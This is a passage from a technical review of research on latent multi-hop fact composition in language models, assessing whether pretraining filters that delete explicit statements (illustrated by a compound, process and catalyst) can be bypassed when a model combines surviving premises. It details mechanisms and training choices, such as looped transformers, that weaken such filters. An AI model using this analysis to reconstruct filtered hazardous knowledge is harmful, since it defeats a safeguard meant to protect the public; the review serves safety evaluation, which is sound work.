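In the hidden-city experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about five real cities under code names such as "City 50337". Each statement gave a distance or direction to a known city. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances, so that the model couldn't pick the nearest neighbour or match a memorised figure. When asked directly which city a code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average. Another question, about local food, required it to combine the city it had inferred with something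 it already knew. It assigned 57% probability to the right food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

Other tasks needed even more pieces of evidence. In one, models saw only the results of individual flips of a biased coin, and the researchers tested whether they could tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. From the probabilities the models gave, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given.

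These models were much weaker at combining two things they had just learned. In one task they inferred simple arithmetic functions from example inputs and outputs. When they had to apply one such function after another, they beat the baseline by only 6%, even though the researchers had trained them on combinations of other functions. This fits Balesni and colleagues' later finding that models do badly at combining two new pieces of knowledge and better when one piece is old.

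*Connecting the Dots* concludes that the models of the time were unlikely to show the ability in cases that matter for safety, because real cases would need much more complex inferences. The experiments also relied on special datasets with thousands of consistent hints. A real corpus would have fewer hints, mixed with irrelevant text, which might make the inference harder, although the paper notes that the greater variety of pretraining text could also help.

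Later studies extended this kind of inference mainly to a model's own behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code, and the models could then describe the code they write as insecure. In another, training a model to give 19th-century names for birds made it generally act as if it were the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups the results of *Connecting the Dots* with the finding that models can describe their trained behaviour, because in both the model infers a common pattern from many observations.

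In each of these inferences, the model reached a conclusion that no training document states, although none of the inferences is a deduction from two premises.

### Taking real facts out of the training text

The closest experiment to an explicit-statement filter was designed to test influence functions, which are methods for estimating which training examples led a model to a particular output. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the text that supports a given real fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Comparing them shows whether a model learned the fact from that text.

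This experiment handles the removal correctly, but it wasn't meant to test composition. The researchers note that a model may learn something by combining other things it has learned, in which case removing a set of examples can't isolate it. They tried to avoid this by choosing facts that plausibly depend on specific examples, whereas a test of a filter would need facts that can be inferred from premises left in the training data. The models also knew very little, and a model can't combine premises it doesn't know. One model trained on 5.6 billion tokens answered only 3.6% of the benchmark's 7,731 questions correctly.

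Sindlinger and colleagues discuss other studies that bear more directly on the question. Christoph and colleagues found that models could recall some facts even when the two things the fact connects had no matched appearance together in the training text. They attributed this to transfer from related facts and to answer priors, which make some answers likely whatever the question. In two other studies, removing or disguising mentions of an entity kept models from learning facts about it. This is closer to what a topic filter does, because it also removes the premises that mention the entity.

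Research on grammar has found, as with facts, that models handle the removal of natural material better than the addition of invented material. When Misra and Mahowald removed a rare English construction ("a beautiful five days") from the training text, the models still learned to handle it from related constructions. Oba and colleagues inserted invented words and found that the models learned from direct examples but not from indirect ones. Sindlinger and colleagues caution that success after filtering may come from word patterns left in the text rather than from generalisation.

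A model can also answer correctly about a removed fact without combining other facts it learned. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examined a model trained on only part of TOFU, a set of invented biographies. A considerable share of its answers still contained the missing information. The paper suggests that the model could infer some of it because the missing examples resembled the ones that remained. To show that a filtered model combined two premises to reach a removed fact, researchers would also have to remove one of the premises and check that the correct answers disappear.

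### How close each design comes

The table compares the main experiments with the case a filter creates. The last column gives results without a chain of thought.

| Case | How the model learned the facts | Real or invented | Conclusion in the training text | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | Pretraining | Both real | Removed | Unknown |
| Spouses and birthplaces, separate documents | Fine-tuning | Both invented | Absent | Chance |
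| Spouses and birthplaces, shared documents | Fine-tuning | Both invented | Absent, but premises together | Above chance |
| Invented people linked to real things | Fine-tuning, then pretraining knowledge | One of each | Absent | About 20% |
| 100,000 people, single facts only | Pretraining | Both invented | Absent | 1–2% |
| 100,000 people, composed facts added | Pretraining | Both invented | Apparently present | Up to 76% (GPT-2 design) or 78% (Llama 3 design) |
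| Hidden cities | Fine-tuning, plus known geography | Real cities under code names | Absent | 56% |

Unlearning experiments don't fill the gap in the first row. They usually start from a model already trained on the target fact, and Wang and colleagues point out that common benchmarks such as TOFU don't test whether the model can reconstruct that fact from related knowledge.

The failures in these experiments may overstate how safe a filter is, because the invented people and places had few connections to anything else the models knew, and the models were small or are now old. The experiments may also understate it, because the researchers made sure the models knew the premises by repeating them in many wordings or over many passes. A model may never learn a premise that appears once in an obscure manual, and it can't combine a fact it hasn't learned. The researchers also asked the right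 question, which a person who doesn't know the conclusion might not think to ask.

For a premise that many documents repeat, the 20% result is probably a better guide than the results near zero, because the bridge entity is real and the answer is certainly new. But the 20% result comes from one 8-billion-parameter model answering questions about subjects such as programming languages and countries. The rate could be quite different for a larger model with two real premises.

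## Why do models fail, and what removes the failure?

To combine two stored facts without writing anything down, a model must look them up one after the other, and the second look-up is usually the one that fails. Researchers have proposed several causes, all involving how a model spreads its knowledge across its layers. In small models, they have removed much of the failure through extra training or changes to the network's design.

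### One question, layer by layer

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Each token enters the bottom layer as a list of numbers called its embedding. Each layer updates the numbers at every position in the text, using information from earlier positions. The updated list is called the position's hidden state. The model converts the top layer's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. A model that has to answer immediately can go through the layers only once before it starts its answer.

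Suppose the question about compound K has three tokens, "K", "made by" and "needs catalyst". In the lower layers, the hidden state at "made by" receives information about K and comes to represent process P. In higher layers, the hidden state at "needs catalyst" receives information about P, and the model has to look up which catalyst P needs. Because the bridge entity, P, appears partway up the stack, the fact that P needs catalyst C must be available in the layers above that point.

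Researchers can watch this happen with the logit lens, which decodes a hidden state from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and shows the most likely token. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to an eight-layer transformer they had trained on invented facts. By layer 5, the bridge entity had a high probability at the position of the first relation. Above that layer, the probability of the answer rose at the position of the second relation.

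*Layer-Order Inversion* found that in some models the answer can become readable in an earlier layer than the bridge entity, which is hard to explain if the model looks up the bridge entity first and then the answer.

### Three possible causes

The model may have stored the second fact in layers that run too early. When it learns "P needs C" from a sentence that names P, P is available from the first layer, so the early layers can learn the fact. In the two-hop question, the model works out P only after those layers have run, and the later layers have different weights, so they may not hold the fact. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, saw a version of this in an eight-layer transformer. When the question used facts that the model had never combined with others in training, the bridge entity (the equivalent of P) became readable only at layer 7 or later,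 which left almost no layers for a second look-up.

A second possibility is that the model finds P but in a form it can't use. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns the bridge entity, P, as an output, which is a hidden state that makes "P" the likely next token. To look up what P needs, the model has to use P as an input, and a hidden state that works well as an output may work badly as an input. Written composition avoids this problem because the model writes "P" and then reads it back as an ordinary embedding.

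Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested this idea on a small model with the GPT-2 architecture. They took the model's hidden state after the equivalent of "K, made by" and substituted it for P in the one-hop question "P, needs catalyst". If the two forms of P were interchangeable, the model should have answered C, but it failed completely for facts it had never combined.

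The researchers then added training examples in which each bridge entity maps to itself ("P" gives "P"). In the easiest version of the task, models with several current designs then answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly, although they had trained on no two-hop examples. Their accuracy fell steadily as the researchers raised the number of relations per subject from one to nine. *Feature Resemblance* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves that in one stylised setting a model needs examples that map bridge entities to themselves.

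A developer can't count on this cause to protect a filter. Lin and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining already supplies something like the missing examples, because models learn to copy and repeat text. They also recovered much of the lost accuracy on the harder versions by starting from smaller weights or using more weight decay, a routine setting that keeps weights small during training. A developer could change either setting for unrelated reasons and reduce the failure without noticing.

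Lin and colleagues doubt that their repaired models take two steps. Even a single-layer model can solve the easiest version, and their analysis suggests it does so by linking the subject directly to the answer. They found signs of the same direct link in large pretrained models after fine-tuning on single real facts. Given a prompt that left out the middle relation, such as one asking in which city a novel "was born", the models gave more probability to the birthplace of the novel's author. This increase was associated with correct answers to the full two-hop question.

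Even if a developer filters out every page that mentions both K and C, the model might still associate them, because the link comes from the premises.

The remaining explanation is that the upper layers never learn to look up what P needs, which a two-hop question requires them to do. If the lower layers find C whenever the model reads "P needs", the upper layers only have to pass C on to the output.

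### The second fact needs practice as a second hop

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 facts, 40,000 in all. The model trained on all of these single facts and on 273,600 two-hop facts built from 95% of the single facts. The other 5% appeared only as single facts. This setup comes from a 2024 study of two-hop reasoning by Boshi Wang and colleagues.

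After 3.5 million training steps, the result depended almost entirely on the second fact. The table also includes results for a looped version of the model, which passes its hidden states through the same layers twice.

| First fact in training | Second fact in training | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in combinations | Used in combinations | 100% | 100% |
| Only by itself | Used in combinations | Over 80% | 97% |
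| Used in combinations | Only by itself | About 0% | 97% |
| Only by itself | Only by itself | About 0% | 84% |

The researchers checked the first look-up with a patching test. They took a two-hop question that the model could answer and replaced the hidden state for its bridge entity at layer 5 with one from a different fact that has the same entity as its answer. In the invented case, this would mean using the hidden state for P from a question about another of P's products. If the model represents P the same way whichever fact leads to it, it should still answer C.

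Early in training, replacing the hidden state usually made the answer wrong. Later, the model still answered correctly when the replacement came from facts it had practised combining, and later still when it came from facts it had only read in isolation. Each improvement coincided with a rise in accuracy on the matching kind of two-hop question. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the model was using that hidden state. The first look-up therefore worked in this model even for unpractised facts, and retrieving the bridge entity too late can't fully explain the failure.

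To study the second look-up, the researchers tested how much the upper layers compute. They tried to predict the top layer's hidden state from layer 5's with a linear map, which can only rescale, rotate and mix the numbers in a fixed way. The prediction was almost perfect for one-hop questions, as expected if the lower layers had already found the answer and the upper layers only had to convert it into output. It was much worse for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had to bring in the bridge entity and do the second look-up.

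When researchers stopped the top three layers from reading the position of the bridge entity in a two-hop question, accuracy fell almost to zero. Stopping the same layers from reading the subject of a one-hop question barely changed accuracy.

The model lacked only the ability to use certain facts in its upper layers, and a little more training substantially raised its accuracy on the questions it had failed. The researchers trained only the top three layers, using the 5% of facts that had never appeared in combinations. They presented these facts as pairs of hidden states instead of tokens and used no new two-hop examples. This training ran for 7,750 steps and took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training.

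### What this means for a premise that survives filtering

In the invented case, the second fact is "P needs C". An explicit-statement filter would keep a sentence saying that an everyday solvent, also made by P, needs C. But that sentence combines "the solvent is made by P" with "P needs C", so it gives the model practice at using "P needs C" as a second hop. The model may still have read "K is made by P" only in isolation. This combination corresponds to the second row of the table, where the ordinary transformer succeeded more than 80% of the time.

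So a filter can remove every combined fact about K and still leave the model able to combine facts about K. The filter is safer if P is an obscure process with one product, because hardly any text would then use "P needs C" in a combination, and less safe if P makes 40 harmless products that people write about.

The results with invented people fit this pattern. Facts about the second group of invented people in Karmim and colleagues' study had never appeared in combination, and the models almost always failed to combine them. Facts about the programming language Scala probably had appeared in combination, which may be why Llama 3 8B did better with one real fact.

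A developer could in principle respond with a different filter that keeps "P needs C" but removes sentences that combine it with the products of P. This filter would delete a lot of useful text, because people tend to ask which catalyst a product needs without caring what the process is called. It would also depend on the model having an ordinary transformer design.

### Running the same layers again

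A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, runs its hidden states through the same set of layers more than once, using the output of each pass as the input to the next. Running four layers twice takes as much computation as running eight separate layers once, but requires about half as many weights.

The second pass runs through the same layers as the first, so if the model learned "P needs C" in layer 2, it can use that fact after it has found P. Sharing weights also encourages the model to represent P in one way, because the same layers have to handle P whether it comes from the text or from the previous pass. Zhang and colleagues measured this by comparing the hidden state for the bridge entity at layer 5 with the one that the same entity produces at layer 1 when it appears in the text. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same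 direction and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.81 in the looped model and about 0 in the ordinary one.

Kohli and colleagues trained four-layer models on data from the same recipe, with 2,000 entities, 40,000 facts and 5% of the facts never used in combinations. They tested the models on questions that combined two facts from that 5%. A model that ran its layers once failed completely. A model that ran them twice reached high accuracy after about 7,000 epochs (an epoch is one run through the whole training set), and one that ran them four times did so after about 2,000. The four-pass model also took fewer hours to train, even though each step took more computation. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, with the same computation as the two-pass model, never succeeded however long it trained.

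The looped model learned to combine facts in three stages. It first memorised its training examples. After much more training, it could answer new questions built from practised facts. It began to combine facts it had never seen combined only once it could do this almost perfectly. A developer who tested such a model during the second stage would see it combine familiar facts well but fail to combine the kind of facts a filter leaves behind.

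Looping also let models handle longer chains. In a smaller invented world, Kohli and colleagues trained models on chains of increasing length. One model needed over 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four facts, but then learned chains of up to 19 with very little extra training. A model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 facts, and handled up to 24 when given more passes at test time. Too many passes made the answers worse. All the facts in these chains had appeared in combinations during training, so these results show how far a model can extend a skill it already has.

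### Why plain looping falls short

Looping works less well when the facts a model hasn't practised combining are further from those it has. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) built two worlds of 500 invented entities each, with the same relations but no entities in common. Training included all 5,000 single facts about each world, but two-hop facts only about the first. A plain looped transformer with two passes correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first world and only 8.3% about the second.

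The model's first look-up worked, giving the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 after the first pass in both worlds. But the hidden state matched the entity's embedding poorly, with a cosine similarity of 0.33 in the first world and 0.27 in the second. The second pass runs layers that have learned to take clean embeddings as input, and this hidden state was much noisier.

The researchers confirmed this by repairing the hidden state without further training. Between the two passes, they identified the entity that the hidden state favoured and mixed in that entity's embedding. When the embedding made up 10% of the mix, accuracy on the second world rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At around 50%, accuracy was close to 100% in both worlds. This is strong evidence for the output-and-input explanation, because the facts, the weights and the number of passes all stayed the same.

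DiscoLoop builds the repair into the network. After each pass except the last, it works out the probability p_v that the hidden state h gives to every token v. It then averages the embeddings W_v of all the tokens, weighted by those probabilities, and adds the result to h:

next input = h + α · norm(Σ p_v W_v)

Here α sets the strength of the addition, and norm puts the average on a standard scale. If the model assigns nearly all its probability to P as the bridge entity, the average is almost exactly the embedding of P. The second pass therefore gets much the same help as it would from "P" in a chain of thought, though the model never writes the word.

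DiscoLoop reached nearly perfect accuracy on both worlds, and most of the improvement came suddenly around epoch 500. On questions that needed three facts about the second world, it scored roughly 65%, while the plain looped transformer stayed near zero.

Two differences probably explain the contrast between 8.3% here and the success of plain looping in Kohli and colleagues' study. Kohli and colleagues held back a scattered 5% of facts within a single world, so the model had practised combining other facts about the same entities. They also gave the model about seven two-hop facts for each single fact, while Fu and colleagues gave only two for each fact about the first world and none for the second.

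### From invented worlds to web text

These models are very different from a commercial language model. By epoch 7,000, the two-pass model of Kohli and colleagues had processed about 2.2 billion examples (7,000 × 313,600), all drawn from one small set of facts. Developers usually train a model on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are small and highly structured, and do not claim that the results carry over directly to large models.

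Real text may also combine facts too rarely for models to learn to do so. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2024 study by Boshi Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary transformer learned to answer new questions about practised facts only when training included more than about 5.4 two-hop facts per single fact. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, a Wikipedia-based question set, the ratio is about 0.5. But that is an average over one dataset, and the ratio for a well-known industrial process could be far higher.

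Most of these experiments also differ from pretraining in that they trained models to predict only the answer, not every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, rebuilt the two-world task as short sentences to see whether this matters. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, a plain looped one and DiscoLoop all scored 1.2% or less on the second world, whichever objective they were trained on. DiscoLoop's success therefore depends on details of the set-up. Zhang and Chen think it failed here because it feeds its first-pass answer back to the position where it has to answer, so it can copy that answer, which removes the pressure to learn a proper second look-up.

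Zhang and Chen designed Baton, a family of looped models that prevents this copying by passing the bridge entity to the second pass as an embedding in a separate slot. One version, trained to predict only answers, reached 99% on the second world and stayed there. When trained to predict every token, Baton peaked at an average of 78% over six runs but had fallen to 49% by the end of training. It could still recall both facts but increasingly failed at the second look-up. They traced part of the decline to training the model to predict the other words in two-hop sentences, but could not fully explain it.

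Pretraining may therefore somewhat hinder latent composition, even in a network capable of it. It's hard to say what this means for a large model, because a developer who trains on the text only once might stop before the decline, or before the ability has appeared at all.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested ordinary pretraining at a much larger scale, with models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on up to a trillion tokens. In seven short sentences, the prompt gave three people's birth years, linked three other people to them by shared birth year, and asked for a birth year that took two steps to find. Guessing would score 33.3%, and no model reliably did better. Since these models failed with the facts in the prompt, they would presumably do no better with facts in their weights. But Balesni and colleagues found that finished models can directly combine facts in a prompt, so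 later or longer training seems able to supply whatever the models in this test lacked.

The evidence that looping helps with real language is weaker. Zhang and colleagues wrote facts from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts about real people and things, as natural-language questions. Their looped models answered 62% to 66% of two-hop questions in which neither fact had appeared in a combination, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on invented symbols. However, the researchers chose a part of the data centred on 100 unusually well-connected people to supply 7.2 two-hop facts per single fact, and the models still trained only on this material. The paper also gives two different figures for looped models on the hardest questions about invented facts, 84% in the main results and about 60% in an appendix.

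Fu and colleagues wrote their two worlds in simple English, with sentences such as "Finley's teacher is Anya". DiscoLoop scored around 95% on the second world, while plain looping mostly failed. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) reports that in Ouro, a family of looped language models with ordinary pretraining, later passes correct some two-hop answers that the first pass gets wrong, but the facts in that test were in the prompt.

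Fu and colleagues also pretrained three looped models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages and mathematical text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven general benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for plain looping. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model can combine two facts from its weights, so it is unknown whether DiscoLoop improves this ability after ordinary pretraining. If the small benchmark gain holds at larger scale, developers would have a reason to adopt DiscoLoop even if they weren't trying to improve latent composition. A filter that relied on the old design's failure to combine facts could then stop working.

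## Is the failure shrinking in frontier models?

The most capable models now combine stored facts far more often than their predecessors did. In a recent test on real facts, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) answered 60% of two-hop questions without writing any reasoning, while OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) answered about 10%. The cause of the improvement is much less clear. Between the two releases, developers scaled up training, taught models to reason at length, and may also have changed the design of the networks. The cause matters to anyone who relies on a filter, because gains from scale could level off, while a new design could end the failure in a single release.

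### The compositionality gap

Researchers often measure the failure with the compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues first documented in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. In the relative form that Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) use in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, the gap is

G = 1 − (questions with both facts and the combination right) ÷ (questions with both facts right)

If a model knows both facts behind 80 two-hop questions and answers 32 of those questions directly, the gap is 1 − 32/80, or 60%.

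How well a filter works depends on both the gap, G, and how often the model knows both premises. The share of removed statements that a model can produce by composition is the share for which it knows both premises, multiplied by 1 − G. If a model knows both premises for half of the removed statements and has a gap of 60%, it can produce 20% of them. A later model with the same gap that knows both premises for 90% of the statements can produce 36%, so the filter is weaker even though the model is no better at composition.

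*Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026) tested GPT-J-6B, a model from 2021, and Llama 3 8B, from 2024, on questions that need two to four real facts. GPT-J knew all the facts behind 1,250 questions and answered 408 of those questions correctly. Llama 3 knew all the facts behind 2,508 and answered 1,214 correctly, about three times as many. Its wider knowledge accounts for a factor of 2.0, and its lower failure rate on questions whose facts it knew (52% instead of 67%) accounts for a factor of 1.5. The two models are close in size, so parameter count explains little of the difference. Some of the correct answers may come from shortcuts.

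### Larger models of the same family

Khandelwal and Pavlick came closer to isolating the effect of model size by comparing models within a family. They showed each model ten examples of a task, with answers but no intermediate steps, and then asked a new question from the same task. There were four tasks with 100 questions each. Two required stored facts (the capital of the country a park is in, and the birth year of a book's author), one asked for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, and one was arithmetic.

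The gap fell from 72% in the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% in the one with 405 billion. In OLMo 2, a family of open models, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. The improvement slowed as the models grew, and the gap didn't shrink at all between the Llama 3 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. That last comparison is imperfect because the larger model had also gone through instruction tuning. The averages also mix factual questions with word puzzles and sums.

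On these numbers, making a model larger reduces the failure only up to a point. That plateau would help a filter only if the failure rate stayed high, and a gap of 39% means that the model still succeeds on 61% of the questions whose parts it knows.

Some of these successes may not be composition. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge entity in the hidden states of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the opposite showed up clearly in the middle layers, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director didn't show up at all, even in correct answers. The model seems to go straight from the film to the year. Such direct answers were most common on tasks where adding a fixed vector to the subject's embedding gives a result close to the answer's representation.

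Khandelwal and Pavlick don't establish how the model learned these direct links. If it learned them from pages that mention the subject and the answer together, an explicit-statement filter would remove at least some of those pages. If the links form from the separate facts, as Lin and colleagues found in small models, the filter would leave the links intact.

*Physics of Language Models* gives an idea of how much pretraining models need before they start to combine facts they know. In its birth-year test, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better than guessing. They scored about 50% after a trillion tokens, while guessing would score a third. This advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

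### Countries are easier than years

Shortcuts are the main reason to distrust tests on real facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) built a test meant to exclude shortcuts. One of their examples is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model should recall the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But Johansson is American and often mentioned with the United States in text, so a model could answer correctly without using any fact about the Olympics.

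They therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. They also chose relations carefully and removed cases where a model might guess a common answer or exploit a partial match. On the remaining questions, they measured latent composability, which is roughly 1 − G.

The results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when it was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. The models also did much better when they could write out their reasoning.

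The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with a general inability of language models to combine facts they know. It also shows why an average over many question types is a poor guide to any particular filter. The bridge in the invented example might behave like a country if it is a process that makes many products, or like a year if it is an obscure process.

Models may get more practice combining facts about countries than facts about years. People often write sentences that combine facts about countries, such as which currency to bring on a trip to a famous landmark, so a model practices using "the currency of France" as a second hop. Few sentences require it to work out a year and then recall something else about that year. This explanation would fit the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which the second fact needed practice as a second hop, but Yang and colleagues didn't design their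 test to check it.

### Longer chains need more training

A filter is safer if the shortest remaining route to the removed statement is long. In the earlier example of three routes to "K needs C", the route through family F and process S takes three facts, while the others take two. Among the questions whose facts the models all knew, the gap in *Layer-Order Inversion* grew with the number of facts, at least up to three:

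| Facts needed | GPT-J-6B (2021) | Llama 3 8B (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 41% |
| 3 | 73% | 59% |
| 4 | 81% | 59% |

Surprisingly, Llama 3 did no worse with four facts than with three. The paper's analysis of hidden states suggests a reason. On four-fact questions, the answer became readable at the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject, at layer 5.6. The paper found no such reversal on two-fact questions. It proposes that early layers retrieve many things associated with the words in the question, and later layers select the answer. This early retrieval influenced the answer more in weaker models and on longer chains. Some of the success on long chains may therefore come from well-informed guessing. Such guessing would still be a problem for a filter, but it might work less well for facts with few associations.

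Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training longer chains need when such associations can't help. They invented 500 people with 20 relations each, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and arranged the people in five levels so that every relation leads from one level to the next. They trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on all the single facts and a sample of composed questions, then tested it on new combinations.

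With 20,000 two-hop questions in training, the model answered nearly all new ones correctly. With the same number of training questions, its accuracy was only 2.5% on three-hop questions and 2.0% on four-hop ones. To pass 80%, the model needed 10 times as many three-hop questions (200,000) and 100 times as many four-hop questions (2 million). In a smaller world with 250 people and 10 relations, it needed 5 times as many three-hop questions and 20 times as many four-hop ones.

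Questions with more hops need more training data mainly because there are more possible combinations of relations. With 20 relations, there are 20² = 400 two-hop combinations and 20⁴ = 160,000 four-hop combinations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, the model learned the task from the original 20,000 questions. A chemistry corpus might be closer to this restricted case, since writers follow a few routine paths, such as from a product to its process to a catalyst.

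The model also improved abruptly. On four-hop questions, it scored 6.3% with 50 times the original number of training questions and 100% with 100 times the original number. A developer who saw only the first score would have no hint that doubling the training questions would end the failure.

Training on easier questions before harder ones reduced the amount of data needed but didn't stop it from growing. Yao and colleagues also found that the number of layers a model needs grows in proportion to the number of hops, and gave a mathematical argument that this is unavoidable for a model that looks up bridge entities one after another. These results concern new combinations of facts that the model had practised combining. Facts it had only read in isolation, like many of the premises a filter leaves, would presumably be harder to combine.

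### Frontier models that answer immediately

The strongest evidence that the failure is shrinking comes from Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). He asked models questions such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in (1900 + (atomic number of Technetium))?" The model has to recall that the atomic number is 43, add it to 1900, and recall who won in 1943. Greenblatt marked a reply wrong if it began with anything other than the answer.

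Greenblatt's test is closer to the situation a filter creates than the experiments with invented people are, because the facts are real, the models learned both in pretraining, and hardly anyone would have written down the combination. He chose question types on which always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. He also avoided phrases so familiar that they work like names, such as "17th US president", because a model may get from that phrase to Andrew Johnson without a real look-up.

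GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. The table gives results for two models from 2025, with and without filler. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, added to the prompt after the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more positions at which to compute before it replies. The model writes no intermediate step in either case, so both count as latent composition.

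| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Lack of knowledge probably explains few of the failures, at least for Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on this test, but it recalled 99.7% of the single facts and answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly when it could reason in writing.

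Hidden reasoning could have inflated the Gemini 3 Pro figures. Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and counted a response as wrong if it came back with any reasoning. But the service he used might sometimes have failed to return the reasoning. He puts the chance that this seriously inflated the results at a bit under 10%. Gemini's four-hop results are some evidence that it didn't, since hidden reasoning should have made those questions easy and Gemini did no better on them than other models.

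The choice of facts also changed the results a lot. On questions about facts Greenblatt thought were better known, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. If a premise appears mainly in specialist manuals, models like Opus 4 might combine it with another fact less often than the main figures suggest.

Greenblatt also tried two questions that researcher Leo Gao proposed in January 2023, when Gao predicted that future models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. One asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. For this question, the model can look up both numbers at the same time and then add them.

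In Gao's other question, the model has to add Euler's age at death to the number of faces on a cube, then name the element with that atomic number. It can't look up the element until it has the sum. Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, and Opus 4.5 never did. On larger sets of similar questions, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when it only had to add, and 7.3% when it also had to name an element. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and 36.0%.

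So the hard part is still using the result of one look-up to make another, which a model also has to do to get from K to P to C. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the tables, Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three steps perfectly and chains of four more than 75% of the time. The model can evidently follow a chain, but it has much more trouble when it must fetch each fact from its weights.

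A developer should probably give these results more weight than the 20% that Balesni and colleagues found for Llama 3 8B. Yang and colleagues' 5% for questions whose intermediate answer is a year looks dated too, since the intermediate answer in most of Greenblatt's two-hop questions is also a number. However, the two sets of questions differ too much for a direct comparison. None of these figures covers a model from 2026.

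The cause of the improvement is also unclear, because GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from different companies and differ in size, training text, post-training and probably design. Newer models don't always do better, since the newer of the two Claude models did worse. Opus 4.5 was cheaper to use, which might mean it is a smaller model, but price is weak evidence of size.

### Does reasoning training help when the model can't write?

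Much of developers' recent effort has gone into reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching the right answer after a long chain of thought. This clearly improves written composition. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared two reasoning models, which could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, with ordinary models of the same generation. The gap fell from 41% for DeepSeek-V3 to 31% for DeepSeek-R1, and from 49% for GPT-4o to 18% for o4-mini.

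It's odd that the gap didn't fall further, since the models could write down the bridge entity. The prompts gave examples but no instructions, so some models may have misunderstood the task. OpenAI hasn't published how o4-mini differs from GPT-4o, and both can use external tools, so reasoning training may not explain the whole difference between them.

These results don't show whether the same training improves latent composition. It could do so indirectly in two ways, though both are guesses. First, if reinforcement learning makes a model better at recalling single facts, the model will know both premises more often, and it will produce more of the statements the filter removed even if its gap stays the same. Second, developers can train later models on text that reasoning models wrote. That text is full of sentences that combine facts, so it could train a model to use a fact as a second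 hop.

A developer could also turn written composition into latent composition more directly. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) mentions work by Deng and colleagues, who aim to shorten reasoning by training a model to do several steps of its chain of thought in a single pass through its layers. A developer who used such a method to save money might also make the model better at combining stored facts without writing out the steps.

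However, experiments by Balesni and colleagues suggest that practice at combining facts in writing doesn't by itself teach a model to combine them without writing out the steps. Their training examples included written-out steps, and direct answers still stayed at chance. But the experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred chains, which is very different from large-scale reinforcement learning on varied problems.

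Yang and colleagues found that latent composition emerges during pretraining, so reasoning training can't be its only source. Greenblatt tested Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 with their reasoning suppressed, and both did much better than GPT-4. Both models had already been through reasoning training, which could explain the improvement, but better pretraining could explain it just as well.

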